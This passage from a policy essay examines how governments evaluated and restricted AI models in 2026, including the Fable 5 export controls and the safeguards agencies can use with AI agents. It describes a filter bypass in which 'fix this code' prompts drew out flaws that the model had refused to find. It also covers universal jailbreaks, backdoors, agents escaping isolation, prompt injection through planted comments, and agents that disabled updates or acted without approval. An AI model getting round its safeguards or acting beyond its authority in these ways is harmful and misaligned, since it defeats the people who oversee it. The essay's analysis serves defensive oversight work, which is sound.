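The case is weaker as a defence of this particular power. If the concern is dependence, the Pentagon could stop buying Claude and write the same condition into its contracts with other companies. The government told Lin that ordinary procurement rules wouldn't deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, whose model might reach the Pentagon inside someone else's product. Lin pointed to a rule that stops contractors from giving subcontracts worth more than $45,000 to companies the government has barred. That rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include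 some versions of Claude, so the government's worry has some basis, but Michael's memorandum doesn't mention it.

### The case against it

The critics don't generally deny that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. One Just Security article describes section 3252 as a tailored power to override normal contracting to protect the most sensitive military systems, and warns against using it to settle an ideological dispute. Lawfare argues that the government needs no extraordinary power to drop a vendor, and that the statute's verbs describe espionage. A second Just Security article argued that neither section 3252 nor section 4713 supported the designation. The D.C. Circuit has since disagreed about section 4713, at least for now.

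The broader objection is that nearly every software supplier restricts its products. Licences limit who may use a program and for what, and security settings block actions the supplier considers unsafe. If openly enforcing such a limit counts as manipulation, the secretary can threaten almost any technology company that won't accept his terms. CCIA, whose members include such companies, says the ruling could turn a protection against foreign spying into a means of coercion. CCIA has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the majority's definition does seem broad enough to allow that.

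The requirement that exclusion be necessary might still limit the power. A trivial licence term would be a poor reason to declare a threat to national security, and a future court could say so. This protection depends on how closely judges examine the claim that no milder measure would work. Lin demanded evidence for that claim, whereas the D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's wish to avoid a slow inquiry.

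## Who makes the finding and whether others can check it

Judge Lin could compare the Pentagon's reasons with its evidence because the government had filed its whole record publicly. Most findings about AI models are harder to check. The people who test a model may work for its developer, a government institute or an intelligence agency, and they differ in what they can see, what they stand to gain and how much they publish. In 2026 the US government assigned an intelligence agency to decide which new models need special handling, and in June it restricted two Anthropic models without publishing its evidence.

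### Who tests the models

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Interests that might affect the result | What outsiders see | Can the developer reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and UK AISI | Open-weight models in full; closed models as far as the developer cooperates | Each belongs to a government that uses AI and wants its own industry to do well | Usually the methods, scores and margins of error, though some test questions stay private | Yes, in public, and other people can repeat some of the tests |
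| The NSA | Models that developers hand over before release | It exploits software flaws to spy and also helps to fix them | Nothing, unless officials choose to share it | Only if the NSA shows the developer its assessment |
| The developer | Everything, including training data and customer records | It wants to sell the model | Whatever it chooses to publish | It made the finding itself; outsiders can test the released model |
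| An outside auditor | Whatever its contract allows | The developer usually pays it | Depends on the contract | Usually, as the client |

A government tester has less financial stake in a model's sales than the developer does, but it often needs the developer's help to switch off a closed model's filters.

Publication lets outsiders catch mistakes and inconsistencies. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 two different scores on ExploitBench within two weeks, and anyone could see the discrepancy because both documents were public. A classified score could change in the same way without anyone outside the agency knowing.

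According to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by Gizmodo, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order. CAISI still published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July. Those assessments used American models for comparison, but they offer little help to an agency that wants a full evaluation of the American model it is about to install.

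### The classified benchmark

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up a secret test and a voluntary review.

The test is a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model above a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA (the agency that protects civilian government networks) and others. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer is not guaranteed to see the evaluation of its own model.

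Under the voluntary review, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer can help choose. The public may have to wait longer, since the partners get the model first.

The order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing or permit system. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't use the order to demand a correction. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. The public also gets no chance to comment on the criteria, though it usually does when a federal agency sets a standard.

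The benchmark measures how well a model can attack, but not how easily someone could compromise the model itself. An agency would therefore learn only part of what it needs to know about its own copy from the designation.

### What officials had built by August

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework for the voluntary review was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The administration would not publish the framework, even though the order classifies only the benchmark and the threshold. The official said that although the other parts were unclassified, that did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

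People briefed on White House meetings held the next day told Axios part of the framework's contents. It defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. The companies at the meeting agreed to these arrangements, according to Fortune (2026), while companies that weren't invited could not see them.

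The framework leaves out open-weight models. An early review would arguably be most useful for them, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against concentrated presidential power, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

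The refusal came in a letter of 30 October. Officials had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list of records they provided. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged internal documents such as policy deliberations. The exemption for classified information is hard to reconcile with the official's comment in August, unless someone has since classified part of the framework. The exemption for privileged documents seems odd for a finished document that officials had already gone over with companies.

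In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could limit outside checking, because UK AISI needs American companies' cooperation to test their closed models before release.

### The promised auditors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence may add another check. It is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start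 work before they have a common standard to apply.

Auditors could help most with questions that nobody can answer by testing the model, such as who can change the weights before delivery and whether an agent can alter the record of its own actions. METR's short investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much outsiders can learn if a company gives them access, and how much they still depend on it for data.

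Companies also pay the auditors who check their accounts. Investors trust the result partly because the law sets standards for the audit and punishes auditors who ignore them. An AI audit under a voluntary agreement has less legal backing, so a government buyer would want to know who chose the auditor, what the auditor was allowed to see and whether the company could keep a bad report private.

### The export controls of June 2026

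Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was open to the public, but filters blocked many requests about security, and the weaker Opus 4.8 answered those instead.

It is unclear whether the government had agreed to the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved it. *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (Uren, 2026) reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried to get Anthropic to delay the release, but the company declined. Both accounts could be true if the company was dealing with several agencies. A written decision at the end of the tests would have avoided the confusion.

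Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The officials decided to restrict the models, and Trump approved the decision soon afterwards, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

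Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

### What Amazon found

Katie Moussouris gives the most detailed outside account of the experiment in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She runs the security company Luta Security, sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic showed her Amazon's unpublished paper, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it.

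According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code". They turned the output into scripts that test whether a repair works, which took several manual steps.

A script that tests a fix has to try the attack, so it may also work as a crude exploit. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that, according to people familiar with Amazon's concerns, the concerns were about scripts of this kind, known as proofs of concept. Anthropic says Fable 5 identified a number of flaws and produced code showing how to exploit one of them.

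Amazon has said little. A spokesperson said that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*).

### Did the prompts get past the safeguards?

Moussouris denied that the technique was a bypass. Repairing code is what defenders most need a model to do, and in her view the prompts worked because they were defensive requests. But Fable 5 had refused to look for the flaws when the researchers asked directly, and it revealed them when they asked for a repair. That is a bypass in the ordinary sense of the word. CAISI had seen something similar in GLM-5.2, which refused openly malicious requests but would write an exploit if the request didn't mention a malicious purpose.

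The label matters less than whether the answers contained anything Anthropic meant to block. After the controls ended, Anthropic published a list under which Fable 5's filters should allow fixing simple or already identified flaws and block writing exploits. Anthropic lists finding flaws that other widely available models could also find as a low-risk use, which the filters often block as a precaution.

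Judged by that list, most of what Amazon got was harmless, but the one exploit demonstration, though simple, looks like something the filters should have stopped. Anthropic described the whole finding as a borderline case involving only routine defensive work.

### Did the technique give attackers anything new?

Anthropic's main reply was that Fable 5 added little to what other models could do. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the order, described the flaws as minor and argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same level of capability. In later tests by Anthropic, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*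 (2026).

These results are good evidence that the output in Amazon's report was not dangerous, although Anthropic ran the tests itself. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had spoken to technical staff involved, also thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models.

The results are weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked. A task that a small model can do is too easy to show whether someone could use the technique to reach the abilities Mythos 5 has and small models lack. An official could accept all of Anthropic's results and still worry about what a more determined attacker would get from the model.

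A harder test could have settled this. Testers would choose tasks that Mythos 5 can often do and Opus 4.8 usually can't, and then try them on Fable 5 using Amazon's technique. Opus 4.8 is the natural comparison because it answers whatever Fable 5's filters block. The share of the extra capability that the technique unlocks would be

**(Fable 5 with the technique − Opus 4.8) ÷ (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8),**

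where each name stands for the number of tasks solved. Suppose Mythos 5 solves 60 tasks out of 100 and Opus 4.8 solves 10 (both figures are invented). If Fable 5 with the technique solves 12, the technique unlocks 2 ÷ 50, or 4%, of the difference. If it solves 55, the technique unlocks 90%, and Anthropic has in effect released Mythos 5 to the public.

The testers would also need to adapt the technique to each task, as a real attacker would. Uren explains that a high result would be serious because Anthropic's release plan depended on the filters, and a method that beat them in general, known as a universal jailbreak, would give Mythos 5's abilities to anyone with a Fable 5 account. According to Uren's account of Anthropic's launch announcement, UK AISI had looked for a universal jailbreak before the release and found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing.

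### Could Anthropic fix it without hurting defenders?

Moussouris argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defence. Anthropic then trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, so she was wrong on the narrow point of whether it could be fixed. But the filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, as she was right to expect some drawback.

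Anthropic didn't say how many more ordinary programming requests the new filter blocks than the old one. The company could run both filters on the same large sample of these requests and publish how many each one blocks. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether the fix was worth it.

If a filter blocks 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times still has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic also claims that the occasional answer that gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and the filter's value depends largely on whether this is true.

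### The government's reasons

Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Newstimes (2026), which describes a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg. But he cited rules on civilian technology that an adversary's military might use for intelligence. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter referred to possible users in China, Russia and other countries of concern.

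Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, gave the fullest explanation at a House hearing in July. He said that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he answered that CAISI handles such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision and said the rules didn't require them to.

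If the controls were based on CAISI's assessment, it would be useful to see that assessment. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This account is secondhand, and the tests may have come after the letter, but it gives Kessler's answer little support.

The concern about foreign intelligence services had some basis, because a company that can't verify its users' nationality can't be sure that none of them work for a foreign military. But no test of the model can settle how likely that is. The government would need evidence about who had accounts, what checks Anthropic made on them, and how much the models would add to what those users could already do with Kimi K2.7 or another downloadable model.

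| Disagreement | What would settle it | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| Did the prompts get past Fable 5's safeguards? | A list of what the safeguards should block, and a count of how often the prompts produced something on it | Anthropic's list, after the controls ended |
| Did they give an attacker anything new? | Tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't, tried on Fable 5 with Amazon's technique | Anthropic's tests of other models on the flaws in Amazon's report |
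| Could Anthropic fix it without hurting defenders? | The share of ordinary programming requests that the old and new filters block | A figure for blocked attacks, but none for blocked legitimate work |
| Might foreign military intelligence services use the models? | Evidence about who had access and what those services already had | A general statement of the concern |

The legal basis was also disputed. The department relied partly on a 2018 power to control emerging technologies, which it had never used before, according to an export control expert who spoke to Reuters. Several experts doubted that the export rules cover access to closed models, which customers use over the internet without receiving a copy. Harvard Law Review calls the question unsettled. A congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked whether the department had gone through the legally required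 interagency and public notice process before identifying the models as an emerging technology.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the letter arrived. More than 80 security executives and experts, later nearly 150, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The administration attacked Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", which had no bearing on whether she had described the paper correctly.

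On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The Commerce Department had evaluated the risk of the model reaching the wrong users, and Lutnick had decided that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls on Fable 5 stayed until 30 June, and Anthropic made that model available again the next day.

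Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes sense if officials had a different worry about each model. Their worry about Mythos 5 would have been who could use it, and a list of approved organisations addressed that. Fable 5 was open to everyone, so its safety depended on its filters, and the controls on it ended only after Anthropic had trained a new filter.

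Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for government tests. The public record doesn't show whether these promises, the new filter, the retests or the open letter did most to change officials' minds. The restoration is therefore poor evidence that the original finding was mistaken. It also isn't evidence that the finding was serious, because a company whose best product is off the market has good reason to fix even a trivial problem.

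Uren blamed both sides. He thought the government should decide such matters through formal assessments, not on the basis of a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He also thought Anthropic had dismissed the government's concerns when it could simply have agreed to re-examine its safeguards.

Anthropic and its partners have since drafted a scale for rating the severity of a bypass from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much the bypass adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. Based on Anthropic's results, the Amazon finding would probably score 0.

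Anthropic's own scale gives this answer, which suits the company. But using the scale would at least require officials and companies to compare a model whose safeguards have been bypassed with the alternatives before anyone acts, and a government tester could do the scoring.

### Is the review really voluntary?

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. The administration approved a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that such a request is hard to refuse when the government has just forced a competitor to withdraw its models.

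The order's promise not to create a licensing system applies only to section 3, and the export controls came from a different law, so both can be in force at once. Just Security argued after the June order that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit scheme with no basis in statute. For the export rules, the Commerce Department could cite a statute, though experts doubt that that statute covers remote access.

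Kessler came close to confirming the critics' view. At the July hearing he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the path in the June order. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model for review has to take that into account. It can't read the threshold, and if it wasn't at the August meeting, it can't read the framework either.

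### The cryptography announcement

A secret finding can be more convincing than the one in June. On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public and say that newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected.

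An outsider can't check the mathematics, but there are other reasons to believe the claim. Two competitors reported the same kind of result, and both are bringing their move to the newer standards forward to the first half of 2027, which costs them money. Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move. Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, and that it concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

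The British confirmation is stronger evidence if the NCSC checked the work for itself. Suppose each of two agencies has a 10% chance of endorsing a false claim. If they work independently, both will endorse it only 1% of the time. If the second mostly relies on the first, the chance that both endorse it stays near 10%. The United States had briefed the NCSC, but the NCSC's own experts can check a mathematical argument line by line.

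The companies could sometimes prove such a claim without revealing the method. Someone else would encrypt a random message with the algorithm in question, and the company would recover it. This works only if the attack is practical. The test couldn't demonstrate an important weakness that makes a code easier to break but still requires too much computation to exploit. The test would also reveal which algorithm is weak, and that alone might help an attacker know where to look.

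The December finding also involved no accusation. It led to advice about replacing old algorithms, and if that advice proves unnecessary, the organisations that followed it lose some time and money. The June finding deprived a company and its customers of a product, and the company had to argue against a letter that did not set out the evidence.

### Secrecy and the right to reply

Governments have good reasons to keep parts of an evaluation secret. Developers could train a model on published test questions, which would make its score mean little. A developer that knew the exact threshold might train its model to score just below it. Instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards are useful to attackers until the developer fixes the flaw, and evidence about foreign spies might expose its source. Companies are also likely to share more information if they trust the government to protect their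 trade secrets.

These reasons apply to test questions, attack methods and intelligence sources, but not to the legal basis for the framework, the terms that companies agree to or how a developer could appeal. The threshold is a harder case. As a compromise, Tech Policy Press suggests that officials keep the detailed benchmark classified but publish a rough test, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

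Findings are also more accurate when the accused developer can reply, because it knows the model well and has a strong motive to find mistakes in the evidence. In June, the obvious comparison with other models became public only because Anthropic made it, after the government had acted. Lin later found that the same administration had punished Anthropic for its speech, which is another reason not to accept an unpublished finding against the company on trust.

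Anthropic was able to draw attention to its case. It obtained Amazon's report, found a respected expert to read it, and had well-known security professionals willing to sign a letter. A small developer with the same evidence might have waited much longer than 18 days.

A right to reply can delay an urgent restriction. If Amazon had found a universal jailbreak, a week of argument before any restriction would have left Mythos 5's abilities open to anyone. A government could restrict the model first and hear the developer soon afterwards, with the restriction lapsing unless officials produce their evidence by a fixed date. The Center for American Progress proposes a similar temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

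Officials can disclose a finding to the developer without making it public. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance before their dispute, so officials could probably have found someone at the company cleared to read a classified assessment. Judges can also examine secret evidence in private. To check a technical claim, officials could ask UK AISI to repeat the test without telling it the first result.

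## The cost of exclusion and the precautions short of it

An agency that accepts that a model poses a risk still has to decide what to do about it. If it excludes the model, it loses the model's help in finding flaws and will probably use another model instead. The argument's last premise is that exclusion is still better, because the risk left after precautions outweighs the model's benefit and exceeds the risk of the alternatives.

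### What agencies did with Mythos

Some agencies apparently thought Mythos useful enough to want it during the government's dispute with Anthropic. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic gave unnamed government partners access, but relied on news reports for details about particular agencies. According to those reports, the NSA and NASA had begun deploying Mythos by about mid-April, and the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, was setting up protocols so that other agencies could use it. One of the two unnamed sources who spoke to Axios said use had spread more widely within the Pentagon. Axios could not determine what the NSA was doing with the model.

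NASA had cut off at least some of its access to Anthropic's services around the end of February, so if the reports are right, it changed course within two months. By then a court had blocked the president's ban, the order that applied to NASA. The NSA's reported use is harder to explain, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, whose exclusion of Anthropic under section 4713 stayed in force. The Pentagon had allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which would cover continuing to use an older Claude model but would hardly cover adopting a new one.

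Pentagon officials praised such models in public. Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary for cyber policy, told a conference that human defenders take days or weeks to patch code, and that models like Mythos could find and fix bad code in minutes or seconds. Emil Michael, whose memorandum had justified the designation, then said that AI that repairs code automatically could clear up decades of neglected maintenance, but acknowledged that attackers could also exploit flaws faster, according to Breaking Defense's *Top Pentagon tech officials optimistic Mythos-style AI tools will improve cyber defense*.

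A government loses more by going without a model when attackers work faster. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) describes a CISA alert of 30 November about ARTEX and similar tools, which let AI agents carry out attacks. CISA said the tools use familiar techniques against familiar flaws, but let attackers work faster and reach more targets.

Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each month of exploiting a particular flaw, and an agency takes three months to fix it. The chance of an attack in that time is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. If AI tools raise the monthly chance to 6%, the total rises to about 17%. The agency can get back to 6% by fixing the flaw in one month, so it has to work three times as fast to stay as safe as it was. (These figures are invented.)

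A model that writes a patch in seconds may not speed up the whole repair much, because somebody still has to check that the patch doesn't break anything. Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, reports that patches to PHP, a common programming language, disrupted the NSA's internal network for classified messages for three days in November. Matishak doesn't connect the failure to AI, but an agency that installs more patches, faster, should expect more failures of this kind.

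### A rival closed model

Michael thought the Pentagon could do without Anthropic. He expected OpenAI, xAI and Google to match Mythos within about a year, and said eight technology firms were getting their AI cleared for classified networks. He was right about OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on UK AISI's cyber range The Last Ones by July. The disadvantage of excluding Anthropic was therefore greatest in the first few months after Mythos appeared, and much smaller by the end of the year.

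It is less clear that switching made the Pentagon safer. Switching to a rival that accepts "all lawful uses" removes the contract problem, but the new model could still be hijacked or contain a backdoor. To know whether switching had reduced those risks, an agency would need to test both models in the set-up it planned to use.

### An open-weight model the agency runs itself

An agency can self-host an open-weight model by downloading it and running it on its own computers. The developer then can't read the agency's prompts, change the agency's copy or switch it off. Self-hosting doesn't remove a backdoor already in the weights or stop anyone from hijacking the model through an email. The agency also has to guard the weights, supply the hardware and add any filters it wants.

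A closed model can offer much of the same protection if the agency controls where it runs, as with Claude at the Pentagon. An open-weight model also gives the agency some independence from the supplier's next version, since the agency can retrain the model it already has.

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on these models, after a seven-month investigation of American companies that use them. The committees' Republican chairmen compared the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but phone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

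The chairmen argue that a model would be harder to remove. Anyone can download, adapt and rename it, then build it into another product without disclosing its origin. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

On security, the committees argue that developers who answer to Beijing choose how a model behaves, and that ordinary evaluations may not detect the differences. This is plausible, but evaluations that can't detect a difference can't confirm it exists. The case then depends on who could have tampered with the model and why, as it did with Kaspersky's antivirus software. A developer that a rival government can pressure seems more likely to plant a backdoor than one that argued openly about a contract. An agency could reasonably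 give that some weight even if it hasn't found a backdoor.

The comparison with Kaspersky and Huawei is weaker for a self-hosted model. The committees accept that running a Chinese model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. A backdoor could still make the model write flawed code, or send data out if the agency had given it a network connection. CAISI's hijacking tests are more direct evidence against some of these models, because a model that outsiders can easily hijack is a poor choice even if its developer meant no harm.

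The House report also presents evidence about the danger of Chinese models in attackers' hands. An American developer reported in September that a new open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The committees also cite public reports that whoever broke into several South Korean financial institutions that autumn used an AI tool running on a DeepSeek model. Keeping these models out of American agencies would not keep them from attackers. If the Zhipu result is right, it also weakens the case for excluding American models because of their hacking skill, since attackers could download a similarly skilled model.

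The committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They also recommend an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product, and a programme to build American open-weight models. The programme may matter most to an agency that wants to host its own model, because the committees found no American open-weight model that competes on price and performance.

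Dependence is a problem with any supplier. In the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026), the chairmen acknowledged that companies may choose Chinese models partly to avoid relying on a few makers of closed models. The Pentagon had made much the same complaint about its reliance on Anthropic.

### A weaker model, or none

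A weaker model would limit the harm from a compromise only if the attacker couldn't bring in a stronger one. An agency that chose the weaker model would also find fewer flaws, though perhaps not many fewer.

David Mussington, a former CISA official, argues in HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* that much of the cyber capability comes from the software that directs a model's work. He cites the AgentFlow project, in which researchers put a mid-tier open-weight model inside a system of cooperating agents and used it to search Google Chrome for flaws. The system found ten previously unknown flaws, including two that let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox, and Google confirmed all ten.

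Mussington concludes that restricting Mythos does little to stop attackers, and that "restraint" is itself a risky policy. His evidence also suggests that an agency could exclude Mythos with only a modest loss if it built a good system around another model. Using no model at all looks worse, because attackers can build such systems too. Without a model, an agency would still have its programmers and ordinary scanning tools, but Mussington worries about rural electric cooperatives and small water utilities, which often have no security team.

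For some jobs, the best choice is to use no model. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the NSA, CISA and the British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies, suggests that organisations consider dropping low-value tasks instead of giving them to an agent.

### What each precaution closes

That guidance, published in May 2026, a few weeks after the reports that the NSA was using Mythos, recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work. It also describes how to limit the damage an agent can do. The table matches seven precautions, most of them from the guidance, to the routes to compromise described earlier.

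| Precaution | What it closes or narrows | What it costs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, with a fingerprint check | Remote changes by the supplier; later tampering with the files | The agency misses improvements | Anything already in the weights |
| Independent testing of every new version | Open changes, and accidental loss of resistance to hijacking | Delay, and skilled testers | Backdoors with a secret trigger |
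| Isolation from outside networks | Commands from outside, and secrets sent out | Staff carry files by hand; the model can't look anything up | Instructions planted in those files; bad advice |
| Narrow permissions | The harm from any compromise | More setting up, and more tasks the agent can't finish | Misuse of the access that remains |
| Human approval of consequential actions | Harmful actions that a reviewer can recognise | Slower work, and reviewers' time | Harm that looks routine |
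| Logs the agent can't change | Undetected hijacking and misuse of logins | Storage, and staff to read them | Harm done before anyone looks |
| A second supplier | Refusal or withdrawal by the first | Two contracts and two rounds of testing | Weaknesses that both models share |

Fixing a model's weights protects an agency less over time, because the copy keeps its weaknesses while attackers publish new ways to exploit them. The agency therefore has to replace the model eventually, and each replacement gives the supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's systems, another chance to introduce a backdoor.

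Isolation also has to be maintained, since OpenAI's agents escaped a second time after the company had fixed the first flaws. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work. This advice is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, but it also makes sense for government agencies that use them. The government's new advice on securing test environments is voluntary (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

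The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an example of why permissions matter. An organisation lets an agent install patches and gives it permission to change files almost anywhere. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, even though the employee isn't authorised to delete logs. If the agent's permissions had covered approved patches but not the logs, it could not have deleted them, however persuasive the request.

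Requiring human approval for every action takes a lot of staff time. If an agent proposes 400 actions a day and each needs two minutes of review, the reviews take more than 13 hours. If only 20 actions need approval, a reviewer could spend ten minutes on each and finish in under three and a half hours. Under the guidance, the system's designers or operators choose which actions need approval, because an agent that has gone wrong could otherwise classify its own next step as harmless.

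The designers may not foresee every harmful action. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out its user's request. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't reverse it. An approval rule written for deleted files and large payments would probably have missed it.

Logs are most useful for investigating what happened after the fact. Agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and their records are long and repetitive. The guidance describes an attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they record a trusted agent doing its usual job.

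A second supplier's model can also check the first one's work. If each model misses 20% of flaws and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of flaws will get past both. But Michael predicted that rival models would have "mostly the same data" and become more alike. That would make it easier to replace one with another, but also make them more likely to miss the same flaws. If they always missed the same ones, 20% would still get past both.

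None of these precautions reliably stops a model with a backdoor from giving subtly bad advice that people and other models accept. They also don't make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse, though a second supplier may offer one that will.

### One model in two jobs

Suppose an agency has a model about as capable as Mythos and is considering two uses for it. In the first, the model scans source code on an isolated computer like the one described earlier, and staff carry files in and out on a disk. A programmer and a model from a second supplier check every proposed repair before anyone installs it.

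In the second, the model is an agent with administrator rights on the agency's live network. It reads security alerts and support requests, changes settings, and installs patches by itself.

An attacker can try to compromise the model in either job. A comment hidden in open-source code might describe a faulty function as safe. If the comment misleads the scanner, the agency misses a flaw that it would probably have missed without the model. A line planted in a support request could lead the live agent to create an account for the attacker or turn off the alarms. A backdoor is also more dangerous in the live agent, because an outsider can send the agent the trigger and the agent can act at once.

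The live agent might also do harm without an attacker. The guidance gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and disables security updates because they require restarts. A scanner with the same poor judgement could only recommend disabling them.

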